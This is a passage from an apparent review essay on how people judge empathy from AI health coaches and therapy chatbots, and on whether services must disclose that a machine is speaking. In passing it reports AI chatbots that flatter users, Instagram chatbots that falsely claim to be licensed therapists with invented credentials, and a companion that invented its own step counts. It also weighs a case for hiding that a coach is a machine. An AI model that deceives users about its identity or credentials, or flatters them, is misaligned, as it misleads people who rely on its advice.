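At the end of the second study, participants could save a link to the service that had supposedly provided the answers. Of those who thought the answers came from a doctor, 19.3% saved the link, compared with 18.5% of those who thought they came from a chatbot. The difference was not significant. Saving the link was the study's only measure of what people did, and it takes much less trust than a medical decision such as booking a colonoscopy.

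Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, compared the label with the content of the advice. They showed 1,502 American adults advice from a nurse, from a specialised "AI nurse" or from ChatGPT. In two of the scenarios, about diet and chest pain, the advice either matched common expectations or went against them. For example, the expected advice for lowering cholesterol was to cut down on saturated fat, and the unexpected advice allowed full-fat dairy but reduced carbohydrates.

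For these two scenarios, participants rated the credibility of the nurse's advice at 3.53 out of 5, compared with 3.13 for the AI nurse and 3.21 for ChatGPT. The gap was smaller when they rated whether the patient should take the advice, with averages of 3.36 out of 4 for the nurse and 3.20 and 3.22 for the two AI sources. On that second question, whether the advice was expected mattered more than who gave it, with averages of 3.40 for expected advice and 3.12 for unexpected advice. If a coach tells someone with stiff knees to walk more, the unexpected advice may therefore reduce trust more than the AI label does.

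The AI nurse was described as a system trained on medical data, but people did not find it significantly more credible than ChatGPT, so calling a program a health coach may not make people trust it more. People who were sceptical of doctors and confident in managing their own health did tend to think the AI nurse was more competent, though the correlation was weak (0.18). Learning that a coach is artificial might even reassure them.

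The most comprehensive figure comes from *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), a meta-analysis of 440 effect sizes from 76,142 participants across two decades of consumer research. On average, people responded less favourably to AI by 0.21 standard deviations. The effect was strongest for robots and other embodied AI and smaller in more realistic studies. In the most recent years it was close to zero, particularly for judgements of competence or performance. However, most of these studies did not concern sympathy or health, and Landrum and colleagues still found a clear gap in July 2025, so the aversion has not disappeared everywhere.

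### When the label reversed the result

*AI therapy is rated higher for empathy until people learn a machine...* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which Samridhi Pareek and Gagan Jain asked 84 graduate students of clinical psychology to rate three excerpts from real therapy sessions and three from a customised version of ChatGPT. The label effect was large enough to change which excerpts the students preferred.

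When the students did not know the sources, they rated the AI's transcripts as more empathetic, more professional and more accurate. The researchers then swapped the labels, and the students gave higher ratings to the transcripts they wrongly believed were human. Finally, when the researchers revealed the true sources, the students rated the real therapists higher on all three qualities, so the AI label must have lowered the AI's ratings more than its wording raised them.

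There are two reasons to expect a larger effect among these students than among patients. The same students took part in all three rounds, so by the last one they knew the researchers had misled them and could probably guess the study's purpose. They were also training for the job that the machine was imitating. Ovsyannikova and colleagues found the opposite with outside readers, who rated AI replies as more compassionate than crisis responders' replies even when the labels identified the AI.

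### Why the same words lose value

Perhaps people doubt that a machine can feel anything, and so discount its expressions of feeling. Rubin's results support this, since the drop was largest for replies about sharing and caring. Participants in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) similarly thought that AI lacked the "resonating" and caring of human empathy, but still described it as understanding and helpful.

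Doubts about feeling can't be the whole explanation, though. In the first study by Reis and colleagues, the AI label reduced perceived reliability as much as perceived empathy, and an AI doesn't need feelings to give correct advice about acid reflux. Participants found the advice equally easy to understand whatever its label, so they did not rate the AI lower on everything. Reis and colleagues suggest that people may expect AI to overlook what is particular about them. Their experiments did not test this idea, but it resembles the complaint of the woman Laura kept asking to walk 10,000 steps. If the idea is right, a coach could regain some trust by showing that it remembers personal details, such as a user's bad hip.

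Another explanation is that a chatbot's sympathy takes no effort. Human sympathy takes time and attention, so it shows that the other person thinks you are worth the trouble. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* presents this difference as one reason why people devalue AI replies. Wenger and colleagues tested part of the idea by asking participants how much effort the responder had put in. Participants found replies more empathetic when they seemed to have taken more effort, but in all four studies they thought the AI had made more effort than the humans. They may have judged effort by how thorough the reply looked, or answered as though the AI were a person. Either way, these ratings don't suggest that readers marked the AI down for lack of effort.

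The effort explanation works better when a person uses AI to write on their behalf. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) analyses 990 evaluations and reports that disclosure made writing seem less trustworthy, caring, competent and likeable, especially when it was social or personal. Readers complained that the writing was less sincere and took less effort. Someone who sends AI-written condolences could have written their own, and a doctor could have answered the patient personally. This may be why people gave Reis's doctor no extra credit for working with AI. Nobody expects a person to write a virtual coach's messages, so the complaint applies less to coaching.

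AI replies are also formulaic. Gueorguieva and colleagues identified ten tactics that people use to express empathy, such as paraphrasing, reassurance and advice, and looked for them in 3,265 AI replies and 1,290 human ones. A typical AI reply first restates what the person said and tells them that their feelings make sense. Sympathy or encouragement may follow, and then advice or information. Extended versions of this pattern matched 83% to 90% of the AI replies in the first sample, depending on the model, and 60% to 83% in a second sample. Human writers varied more. On Reddit, 68% of them mentioned an experience of their own, which the models in the first sample never did.

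Formulaic writing can't explain the label effect in experiments that use identical words under both labels, because the reply is just as formulaic when people think a human wrote it. Readers also seem to like the formula. In the first sample, the AI replies averaged between 4.14 and 4.20 for empathy, and the human ones 3.71. The formula might become a problem for a coach after several weeks, when the user has read the same sequence of restatement, reassurance and advice after every missed walk.

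### From one message to a coach

In most of these experiments, people judge one message at a time, often about somebody else's problem. Ebrahimi, Weisker and colleagues (2026) came closer to coaching in *Beyond the Assigned Label*. They had 187 people hold a live conversation with a mental health chatbot labelled as either AI or human. The label made no significant difference to perceived empathy, satisfaction or how much people felt they had gained from the session. People who were more accepting of AI beforehand found the chatbot more empathetic.

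That result has three limitations. The researchers did not check whether participants believed the label, and anyone who recognised a chatbot despite the human label would have weakened the comparison. A study of this size can reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, and most of the effects Reis and colleagues found were smaller. The study also covered a single session, so it can't show what happens to a bond that develops over months when users know they are talking to a machine.

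Few participants in this research were old. Their average age ranged from 19 to 38 in the studies by Wenger and colleagues and was 47 in the representative British sample. The Duke survey is the most informative about older people, because half its respondents were over about 57 and a quarter were 70 or older. Cavalier and colleagues found no significant sign that the effect of disclosure depended on age. But the Duke respondents were volunteers on a hospital's advisory committee, and about four in five of those whose education was recorded had a college degree. An isolated 80-year-old with little experience of computers might react differently.

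The bigger difficulty in applying these results to coaches is that the experiments compare responses to a speaker believed to be a machine with responses to one believed to be human. Most users of a coaching app already know that it is a program, so they would learn nothing new from a notice. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) provides some evidence of how such a notice affects users. Participants evaluated a sycophantic AI system, one that tended to flatter and agree with them. Compared with no notice, a basic notice that it was AI did not significantly change any of their perceptions of it. More explicit warnings about the flattery reduced trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but did not significantly change how far people felt understood, validated and cared for.

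Disclosure is more likely to change the perceptions of someone who thinks a nurse is typing. A hospital's messaging service could easily give that impression, especially if both nurses and a program use it. The Duke respondents who saw no note probably made much the same assumption, yet compared with no note, the AI note lowered satisfaction by less than a tenth of a point.

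## Do people who know it is a machine still confide in it and bond with it?

Most experiments on labels measure people's reaction to a single message, but someone who uses a health coach for months has time to get used to a program writing the messages. Laura's older users in Boston knew that she was a cartoon and still rated her near the "close friend" end of the scale. Knowing might even help people confide, since someone who has skipped their tablets for a week may find it easier to admit this to a program than to a nurse.

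### An interviewer with nobody behind her

The best-known evidence comes from a University of Southern California experiment reported in *It's Only a Computer* (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, 2014). The researchers recruited 239 adults through Craigslist to talk with Ellie, an animated woman on a screen who asked about such things as sleep and mood, nodded, and said "I'm sorry to hear that" when the answer was sad. They told some participants that artificial intelligence ran Ellie, and told the others that a colleague in another room could see and hear them and was choosing her lines.

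The researchers often told participants something untrue about who controlled Ellie. Software chose her lines in some sessions and a hidden person chose them in the rest (a Wizard of Oz study), regardless of what the participant had been told. The researchers could therefore separate the effect of believing a person was there from the effect of a person actually being there.

People were more guarded when they believed someone was watching, whether or not anyone was. Those who thought Ellie, a virtual human, was automated scored 16.5 on a questionnaire about fear of being judged, compared with 18.6 for those who thought someone was watching (p = .03). They also made less effort to look good, scoring 56.3 rather than 59.8 on a measure of impression management (p = .05). They expressed sadness more intensely in the videos too, according to *Virtual humans inspire patients to open up, USC study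 suggests* (Abrams, 2014).

The differences on the two questionnaires are modest, a little under 0.4 standard deviations. (The paper reports 0.75 for fear of being judged, but its test statistic implies about half that.) The researchers also excluded everyone who gave the wrong answer when asked afterwards who had controlled Ellie. By subtraction, about 64 people, more than a quarter of the participants, had either forgotten what they were told or not believed it. Users of a real health coach may miss or doubt a notice that it is artificial just as often.

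In the "human" condition, an unseen stranger was watching on a screen. One participant complained, "I don't even know these people." The experiment shows that people relax when they think nobody is watching, but not that they would rather talk to a machine than to a nurse they know. Even when a coach is fully automated, people may still read the conversations. A researcher later analysed the recordings of Ellie's interviews, for example, including those of participants who had felt unobserved.

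Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues (2017), in *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms*, later tested virtual interviewers with military personnel in two studies. Open Minds' *Virtual Interviewer Helps Veterans Disclose Post Traumatic Stress Disorder* reports that the interviewer helped them reveal symptoms. But the first study had only 29 participants, and it compared the interviewer with a health questionnaire, so it can't show the effect of believing that no person was there.

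People still use the 2014 result to support claims about coaching. The USC Institute for Creative Technologies, where the researchers worked, notes that a Fast Company article on why AI coaching often works had the study "at the heart of the story". But Ellie interviewed each person only once and did not coach them. Gratch and colleagues mention a study by Vardoulakis in which patients tried harder over time to look good to an animated character, while users of a text-based system tried less hard. If that is typical, the relief of talking to a machine may wear off sooner with a coach that has a face than with one that only sends texts.

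### Would patients rather tell a doctor?

Jorgenson, Ozkes and colleagues (2024) were more pessimistic in *Virtual Assistants are Unlikely to Reduce Patient Non-Disclosure*. They asked people to imagine that a doctor's office was taking their medical history. In one survey, 77 American students mostly preferred to give it to a doctor rather than a virtual assistant. The exception was social history, which included sexual behaviour and drug use. The students had no clear preference on average for this part, but most answers were close to one end of the scale or the other, and some students strongly preferred the virtual assistant.

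In another survey, 144 students said they would be slightly less truthful with a virtual assistant than with medical staff. The exception was again sexual health, where they leaned towards being more truthful with the assistant, but the difference was not significant (p = .12).

Jorgenson and colleagues' explanation is that patients hold things back because they fear a doctor's judgement, and a virtual assistant that takes a medical history will pass it to the doctor, so they have the same reason to hold back. This fits the experiment with Ellie fairly well, since the thought of who was listening also bothered people there.

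They also surveyed 300 American adults about what happens after a patient has confided. Participants read about Robert, an elderly man whose answers suggested, in one version, that he might be suicidal. Either a nurse or a virtual assistant then sought outside help for him. On a seven-point scale, people rated this action about one point less ethical when the assistant took it, although they more often described the assistant as fair and impartial. Users may therefore resent an artificial coach more than a nurse for alerting someone to their remarks, even if the alert is justified.

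The surveys are limited because the students did not actually reveal anything, and nearly all of them were between 18 and 20, an age at which most people have little medical history to hide. The surveys also compared an assistant with a doctor, whereas a user who learns that a coach is artificial still has the same coach. The experiment with Ellie is closer to that situation, but Jorgenson and colleagues point out that confiding in a stranger through a virtual character is awkward, so even the experiment's small effects may exaggerate the advantage of a machine.

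### Easier to tell, or not worth telling

Interviews with chatbot users help explain why people split so sharply. Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors*, talked to 21 Americans who had used chatbots for purposes such as therapy or companionship. Almost all of them regarded the chatbot's empathy as a programmed imitation, but almost all also said they shared more when they perceived it. One said "you kind of get to fake yourself into believing" because it is comforting.

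A middle-aged man saw ChatGPT's lack of real empathy as an advantage. He thought he could tell it more than he could tell a person, because he would not feel embarrassed in front of a computer program. By contrast, a woman under 25 would be less willing to talk about her trauma with a chatbot that seemed "too fake or robotic".

Yet the same woman had talked to a chatbot "a lot" about her grief after her father died. She valued the way it remembered earlier conversations and told her that her feelings made sense. So a robotic manner seems to have put her off, rather than the fact that she was talking to software. A plain notice at the start might not have stopped her from confiding, though frequent reminders might have struck her as robotic.

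Knowing that the chatbot was artificial did not protect participants from oversharing. A few typed instead of speaking, because they found it too easy to get carried away in a spoken conversation, but most took no precautions. A few assumed that the makers of an empathetic chatbot would take extra care of their data, which does not follow. About half wanted to know who could see what they had written.

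Cao and colleagues recruited only people who had already perceived empathy from a chatbot, so the interviews can't show how common either reaction is. None of the participants was over 64.

### Bonds with openly artificial chatbots

Confiding in a program once is different from forming a bond with it. The largest set of figures on bonds comes from Woebot, a chatbot that guided people through cognitive behavioural therapy exercises and stated explicitly that it was not human. *Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent* (Darcy, Daniels and colleagues, 2021) analysed 36,070 users' answers to a short version of the Working Alliance Inventory. According to Woebot Health's *Large Scale Study Finds Mental Health App Forms Bond With Users*, the bond scores were comparable to those for therapy with a person and significantly higher than those for computerised therapy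 without a chatbot. HIT Consultant (2021) adds that users reached this level within three to five days, whereas the studies of other treatments had measured the bond after two to six weeks.

The figures show that many people report a bond with something they know is a program. The comparison with human therapists is much less reliable. Woebot's users had chosen the app themselves, and people who dislike the idea of a chatbot therapist were unlikely to download it. The researchers took the scores for human therapists from earlier publications on other patients, who had answered at a different stage of treatment. All five researchers worked for Woebot Health. They could only speculate about the effect of Woebot's openness about being a program, because there was no version that hid it.

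Results were similar for Wysa, a comparable app. Within five days of installing it, 1,205 users with symptoms of anxiety or depression gave it an average alliance score of 3.64 out of 5. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, which summarises the study, counts scores of 3.45 or above as high. But only 226 people answered again three days later, and an early score from someone who soon leaves is weak evidence of a relationship.

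Woebot's maker shut the app down in June 2025, so users who had formed a bond with it could no longer talk to it.

### Three months with Alex

*When Workout Buddies Are Virtual* (Silacci, Cherubini and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer trial that assigned people to their companions at random. The researchers recruited 280 students in Lausanne and gave them all a goal of 10,000 steps a day. Some exercised alone, and some had another student as a partner, whom they could message through an app. The rest had Alex, a character run by GPT-4o, which appeared either as a person in a hoodie marked "AI" or as a cyborg. The researchers told these students from the outset that Alex was artificial. If a student had not been in touch for a day, Alex sent a message at 1 p.m.

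The students filled in questionnaires after one, two and three months. Those with Alex rated their bond with it at about 4.0 to 4.5 out of 7, while those with a human partner rated theirs at only about 2.5 to 2.7. On a separate measure of social presence, the sense of being with somebody, the human partners scored about a point higher.

Alex scored higher partly because the human partners were strangers, and some pairs never exchanged a word. One student who wrote to a partner and got curt replies said it was "like reaching out and getting rejected". A score of 4 is also only the middle of the scale, so the students felt lukewarm about Alex and rather cool about each other. Comparing Alex with a human coach who answered every message would be a harder test.

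Closeness changed little over the three months. The type of partner accounted for roughly a quarter of the variation in bond scores, and time accounted for about 1%. There was no sign that the bond with Alex developed differently from the bond with a human. A few students who had the cyborg described growing closer to it and asked it for advice. Others were unmoved, including one who said "It wasn't a friend or a close person" and that its kind words had not made them more motivated.

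The step counts are consistent with what that student said. People with either version of Alex walked no more than those who exercised alone. Compared with their own starting levels, both groups with Alex did worse than the solo group during the three months, although the paper's summary of results lists this difference as partial support for the prediction that a partner would help. As with Laura in the FitTrack study, a better bond did not lead to more exercise.

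Silacci and colleagues interviewed thirty participants afterwards and concluded that deception by Alex "was not a concern". The students complained instead about repetitive messages, too many exclamation marks and reminders that arrived at stressful moments. They did notice one pretence, which was that Alex reported steps of its own. GPT-4o invented these step counts each hour to keep the student suitably challenged, and several students could not take them seriously. One called them "arbitrary numbers", since "there isn't a person walking in front of me".

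That is encouraging for designers who want to be open from the start, but the interviews took place only once, so nobody tracked suspicion from month to month. The students also knew their partner was a program, so the trial can't show how people would feel if they found this out after two months of believing it was human. Only 141 of the original 280 students answered all three questionnaires, and those who found Alex irritating may well have been among the first to drop out. The participants were about 21 on average, so older people's bonds with an openly artificial companion could develop quite differently.

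### Telling people that the machine cares

In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues, 2023), all 310 participants knew they would be talking to an AI mental health companion, but the researchers described it differently to three groups. They told one group that it cared about users' wellbeing, another that it had no motives, and a third that it was manipulative and would try to deceive them. Participants then talked to it for about half an hour to decide whether they would recommend it to a friend.

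About half of the participants used a chatbot based on GPT-3, an early large language model. It was the same chatbot whatever they had heard about it, but their average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, differed:

| | Told it cared | Told it had no motives | Told it was manipulative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic | 5.24 | 4.15 | 3.88 |
| Trustworthy | 5.13 | 4.59 | 3.81 |
| Effective in giving mental health advice | 4.52 | 3.65 | 3.58 |
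| Felt a personal connection | 4.00 | 3.04 | 3.08 |

The other participants used ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that follows fixed rules. They rated it below 2.1 for empathy and trustworthiness whatever the researchers had told them about it, and the differences between the groups were not significant. A flattering description evidently can't make people rate a chatbot highly if its replies make no sense.

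People were more likely to believe what they were told about the chatbot when it was positive. MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* reports that 88% of those told that the chatbot cared believed it, compared with 44% of those told that it was manipulative. Among people told that it was manipulative who used the GPT-3 version, only 24% believed it, according to Axios' *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI* (2023). Warnings may therefore have less effect when the chatbot is more convincing.

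MIT News also describes a feedback loop, in which people who believed that the chatbot cared wrote to it more warmly and received warmer replies. The data in the paper's supplement support only part of this. Among people who used GPT-3, both sides of the conversation became more negative when the user thought the chatbot manipulative, but the messages of users who thought it caring did not become significantly more positive. The groups are based on what people believed by the end, so a bad conversation could have caused the suspicion.

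The experiment implies that a notice can correctly state that the coach is artificial and still mislead users. "I'm an AI that cares about your wellbeing" identifies the coach as a machine just as clearly as "I'm an AI program". If these results carry over to health coaches, users would trust a coach with the first notice more, and perhaps confide in it more, even though the coach was no better. Pataranutaporn and colleagues warn that companies could use such statements to make a system seem more capable than it is, leading people to follow bad advice.

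The experiment doesn't show how much an honest notice would lower perceived empathy, because every group heard some claim about motives. The 1.09-point gap in perceived empathy between the "caring" and "no motives" groups could mean that the "caring" claim raised ratings, that the "no motives" claim lowered them, or both. "No motives" also isn't a fully honest description of a commercial coach, since the company that sells it has motives.

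## Is there a duty to say whether a human or a machine is speaking?

Identity deception means leading users to a false belief about whether a human or a machine is speaking. Introducing a coach as an AI that cares does not do this, because users are still told that it is an AI. But a service can mislead users about identity without saying anything false. *Evaluating the Quality of Psychotherapy Conversational Agents* describes a therapy chatbot whose description and opening messages did not make clear that it was an AI, so a new user could easily have taken it for a human counsellor.

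*Virtual carers for the elderly* (Garner, Powell and Carr, 2016) calls it "essentially a lie" for a virtual agent to suggest that it is human. But an animated nurse with a human face, however lifelike, does not deceive users about who is speaking if they know it is a program.

### The case for telling people

The most familiar argument is about consent:

1. People are entitled to decide who or what takes part in their health care.
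2. They can't decide this if they are mistaken about who or what is taking part.
3. So a service that uses a machine must not let them believe it is a person.

Rahsepar Meadi, Sillekens and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care*, reviewed 101 articles and found a version of this argument, that patients have a right to know who they are interacting with. *Ethical Decision-Making Guidelines for Mental Health Clinicians* requires clinicians to disclose any use of AI in a client's treatment, let the client opt out, and offer a human alternative where feasible.

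The first premise needs a limit, because patients don't approve everyone involved in their care. Hardly anyone asks which technician will examine a blood sample, and few people would feel deceived to learn that a machine had done it. Consent requires only the facts that might reasonably change someone's decision, and a speaker's identity is one of those facts only if people care about it.

Many people care whether a human or a machine is speaking. Most of Wenger's participants chose a human responder, though they later rated the AI's replies higher. In a student survey reported in *A Hybrid AI-Assisted Framework for Anxiety Support*, 55.0% said they would rather talk to a real person than to an AI therapist, although 58.4% said they would be comfortable discussing their problems with the AI.

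These people want a person to respond, and making them believe that one has responded does not give them what they want. If that is right, a service that hides its use of a machine denies them something they care about and also stops them from looking for it elsewhere. Similarly, a vegetarian who unknowingly eats soup made with beef stock has not got what she asked for, even if she enjoys it.

The preference for a human is mild, and a sizeable minority would choose the machine. But telling everyone does that minority little harm, and people who prefer a human can't act on that preference unless they know which one they are talking to. Some people may prefer not to know. Rahsepar Meadi and colleagues mention a proposal to let users choose a "deception mode", in which the program has more human-like features. Someone who picks that mode has agreed to the pretence, so offering it is compatible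 with a duty to tell everyone else.

Failing to disclose a machine can also harm people who never talk to one. A nurse's message is reassuring partly because it is evidence that a nurse has read what the patient wrote. Suppose a clinic secretly has a program write three in ten of its nurses' messages, and the patients find out. They now have to treat every message as having a 30% chance of coming from a program, even those a nurse wrote. The clinic has lost some of the trust its nurses earned, so it should have disclosed the program even if the patients who received its messages were happy with them.

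Rubin's participants thought less of replies when they suspected hidden AI help. This is slight evidence that suspicion works this way, though it isn't clear whether the suspicion or the lower opinion came first. Rahsepar Meadi and colleagues found concern in the literature that distrust of chatbots could spread to clinicians, which is plausible but only a worry. A duty to disclose would protect trust in nurses only if patients believed that services obeyed it.

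The last argument is that people who follow health advice need to know who is accountable for it. Nurses must follow a professional code and can lose their licence, but Rahsepar Meadi and colleagues note that such codes do not apply to companies that sell chatbots. A user who mistakes a chatbot for a nurse is therefore relying on protection they don't have, and the service should correct the mistake. Some chatbots encourage it. 404 Media's *Instagram's AI Chatbots Lie About Being Licensed Therapists* reports that user-made chatbots on Instagram invented licence numbers, practices and education when asked for their credentials.

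This argument also supports naming the organisation behind the coach. Users who are told only that the coach is an AI know that no nurse is responsible for the advice, but they don't know who is.

### What disclosure might take away

Suppose someone frightened by a new symptom writes to a clinic's messaging service at two in the morning. A program sends a kind and accurate reply. The patient assumes that a nurse is awake and has read the message, and calms down. The reply was meant to help the patient, and a label saying that a program wrote it would have made it less helpful. The patient didn't ask who was writing and might well have preferred not to know then. Insisting on the label seems to put a rule about honesty ahead of the person the rule is supposed to protect.

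The strength of this objection depends on how much comfort the label removes. In the Duke survey, the AI note lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points out of 5, and Reis and colleagues found effects of around 0.3 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen reader who thought the advice came from a doctor would rate it higher than one who thought it came from a chatbot about 58 times in 100, compared with 50 if the label made no difference. Most of the benefit of a good message therefore seems to remain when the label is added.

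The averages may not apply to a frightened patient, who could lose much more than a volunteer judging somebody else's messages. Reis's participants were also less willing to follow advice when they thought AI was involved. If the advice is to go to hospital, that reluctance could do more harm than a lower satisfaction score suggests.

If a service hides that its coach is a machine, patients may find out. Suppose concealment raises satisfaction by the Duke figure of 0.13 points and the chance of discovery is one in ten. Concealment then produces higher satisfaction on average unless discovery lowers it to more than about 1.2 points below what honesty would have achieved. That would be a steep fall on a five-point scale, so a service that cared only about satisfaction might take the risk. If the chance of discovery were one in two, a fall of 0.13 points would cancel the gain. The chance of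 discovery probably grows with use, because a coach sends hundreds of messages and any of them could reveal the program.

The calculation also leaves out what the patient wanted. The extra comfort came from thinking that a nurse was there. If the patient wanted a nurse, the deception didn't provide one, and it may have kept the patient from phoning somewhere that would. If the patient only wanted to calm down, the case for concealment is stronger, but the service would have to ask to know which the patient wanted.

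### The comparison with placebos

Doctors have faced a similar choice over placebos, treatments with no active ingredient that can still relieve symptoms, partly because patients expect them to. If a doctor may give a patient a sugar pill and call it medicine because believing in it helps, perhaps a clinic may let a patient believe that an artificial health coach is a human nurse.

A sugar pill can help only through the patient's false belief, but a health coach's reminders, goals and information can be useful whoever the user thinks is writing. Only the extra comfort of thinking it is a person depends on the deception, so hiding the machine is more like prescribing a real drug and lying about who made it.

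Even placebos may work without deception. In 2010, Ted Kaptchuk and colleagues at Harvard Medical School published a trial of 80 patients with irritable bowel syndrome. Half received no treatment, and the other half took pills that the researchers told them were placebos. After three weeks, 59% of the patients taking the pills reported adequate relief, compared with 35% of the others.

That trial can't show whether telling patients weakens a placebo's effect, because everyone who took a placebo knew it was one. A later trial by the same group, with 262 patients, added people who knew only that their pills contained either peppermint oil or a placebo. On a 500-point severity scale, symptoms improved by an average of 91 points with the open placebo, 100 points with the concealed one and 52 points with no pills. The difference between the open and concealed placebos was not statistically significant.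 Taken at face value, the averages imply that the open placebo had about four-fifths of the concealed one's advantage over no pills.

Woebot's users are perhaps the nearest parallel among chatbots, since they reported a bond with a program that openly said it wasn't human. The placebo trials also suggest how to word a notice. Kaptchuk's team told patients that the pills were inert, but also that placebos had helped people in earlier studies. A notice could likewise introduce the coach as a program that many people have found useful, if that is true, which would encourage users without claiming that the program cares.

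The comparison is limited because the patients in these trials met clinicians who explained the pills, and that human attention may have contributed to the results. An entirely automated coach wouldn't provide it. The label experiments also show that some perceived empathy depends on believing that the coach is human, so a coach that discloses it is artificial will lose that part.

### What Koko told its users

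Koko is an online peer-support service where users write a few sentences about a problem and another user replies anonymously. Koko says that over two million people have used its services, most of them adolescents (New Scientist, *Mental health service criticised for experiment with AI chatbot*, 2023). In January 2023 the service became notorious for supposedly hiding AI from people in distress, although it is less clear what it actually hid.

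Koko co-founder Rob Morris told Gizmodo that the test took place the previous October and lasted a few days (*A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*). GPT-3 drafted a reply to someone's post, and the volunteer helper could send, edit or discard it. *Discord's Kokobot Triggers an Ethics Controversy* reports that Koko offered drafts for 30,000 posts, helpers accepted about half the time, and roughly 4,000 people received the resulting messages. Gizmodo reports that 30,000 AI-assisted messages were sent, so the number sent is uncertain by a factor of about two.

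On 6 January, Morris wrote on Twitter that users in the test had rated the AI-assisted messages significantly higher than messages people wrote alone, and that response times had halved. But "once people learned the messages were co-created by a machine ...", he wrote. Many readers concluded that Koko had concealed the AI from its users and told them later. Edwards, in *Controversy erupts over non-consensual AI mental health experiment*, initially understood it that way too.

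Morris said this was a misunderstanding. In Vice's *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023), he says users learned about the co-writing when they joined, and that each AI-assisted message carried a note reading "written in collaboration with kokobot". Koko's *Can harnessing AI help improve well being* (2023), the statement he published the following Monday, repeats that recipients could see each time that the bot was involved. He told Gizmodo that the "people" who later learned about the machine were himself and his team, who had begun to recognise its style.

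If this account is accurate, everyone involved had some notice in October. The helpers knew because they chose the drafts, and the recipients could read the note when the message arrived. The public heard in January, from a tweet that made it sound as if the recipients had found out after everyone else. New Scientist amended its article after Morris's clarification.

But the account comes from Koko, and neither Vice nor Gizmodo quotes a recipient. Morris conceded that people "could decide to read or not" the note. The introduction to Koko's Discord server promised "real people who truly get you". An upset teenager who had read that promise might not have wondered what "kokobot" had contributed, especially since an older, simpler bot of the same name had already been guiding users through the service.

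The episode is often taken as evidence that disclosure ruins simulated empathy, but it is poor evidence either way. If the note was there from the start, the episode suggests the opposite, because users gave the AI-assisted messages higher ratings with the note in front of them. However, helpers chose when to use a draft, so they may have used drafts on easier posts, and users may simply have liked getting a faster reply. By contrast, in an earlier Koko study described in *Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information*, users rated replies from peers significantly higher than suggestions that the older Kokobot had recycled from past conversations.

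The story has also become less accurate with retelling. Rahsepar Meadi and colleagues cite an author who says that Koko deceived its users by replacing peers with ChatGPT. Peers still sent the messages, and the model was GPT-3, since ChatGPT came out the month after the test.

Some of the criticism would stand even if every recipient had read the note. Luke Stark, who studies information and media at Western University in Ontario, told Vice that the study did not seem to have had an independent ethics review. Elizabeth Marquis, a user-experience researcher, objected that Morris had not mentioned any process for obtaining consent. Morris replied that users consent when they join and that Koko collected no identifying information. He also said that a university would have classed the work as exempt, though he had not asked a review board to confirm this.

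Recipients can learn from a note about the bot who helped to write a message, but not that they are taking part in a test or what could go wrong. John Torous, a digital psychiatrist in Boston, told Gizmodo that anyone working outside the usual standard of care should "overly disclose". Koko did too little by that standard, but it probably made the bot's involvement clear enough for an attentive reader, though not for everyone who uses such a service.

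Co-writing also makes it harder to say whether a human or a machine is speaking. The same note would appear whether the helper had completely rewritten the draft or barely looked at it. Koko compared its drafts to the ready-made birthday greetings on social media, but recipients may most want to know whether another person read their post and thought about it. They can't learn that from the note. With response times down to "well under a minute", some helpers can't have thought for long.

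### When the machine is really a person

Users can also be deceived into thinking that a human is a machine. Brinkschulte, Mariacher and colleagues (2021), in *The EMPATHIC Project*, describe a European project to build a talking, animated coach that would help older people with diet, exercise and social life. Before the software was ready, the team ran a Wizard of Oz study, with a hidden person playing the coach. Tenorio-Laranga, Fernandez Ruanova and colleagues (2019) write in *Designing a virtual coach* that participants "must not be aware of this human control".

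In Spain, 78 people aged 65 or over took part. They signed a consent form, answered questionnaires about depression and quality of life, and chose one of five animated characters. A facilitator then left them alone with a laptop. The hidden operator, or wizard, watched and listened through the laptop's camera and microphone, and either picked a prepared sentence or typed a new one, which a synthetic voice read aloud, typing errors included. Each participant had two conversations of five to ten minutes. The first was an introduction, and in the second the character asked about their eating habits and what they would like to change.

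The researchers had a good reason to do this, because they needed to know how older people would talk to a coach that did not exist yet and needed recordings to train the software that would run it. People who knew that a researcher was typing might have treated the session as an odd video call. The method also revealed problems early. Even with a human in control, the conversations mostly stayed on people's goals and circumstances and seldom reached a plan of action, partly because many participants were content with how they ate.

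The experiment with Ellie supports the scientific case, since people were less guarded when they thought nobody was watching. The same finding points to the ethical problem, because people who think they are alone with a machine may reveal things to a hidden listener that they would not have chosen to tell a stranger. For a chat about vegetables the harm is probably small, though some participants might still mind.

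The American Psychological Association's code allows deception in research only if the study's value justifies it and no effective alternative exists. Researchers must then explain the deception as early as they can and let participants withdraw their data. This explanation is part of the debriefing, which was one of the facilitator's duties in EMPATHIC. In a Wizard of Oz study, a proper debriefing would tell participants that a person chose the coach's words, why the team hid this, and who else would see the recordings. In Spain, for example, three annotators later listened to participants' speech to label their emotions.

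When researchers explain the deception matters too. Tenorio-Laranga and colleagues planned to involve every participant in three rounds of testing between 2018 and 2020, starting with the hidden operator and moving on to real prototypes. Explaining the deception after the first round might make people suspect that a person was also operating the later prototypes. Waiting until the end would leave them with a false belief for up to two years, and they would be comparing a real machine with a person they had mistaken for a machine. Telling them after the first round seems worth the extra suspicion, since the team could truthfully say that the next coach was automatic. Researchers could also warn people beforehand that they won't learn everything about how the system works until afterwards, so that participants have at least agreed to this.

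### The dog on the tablet

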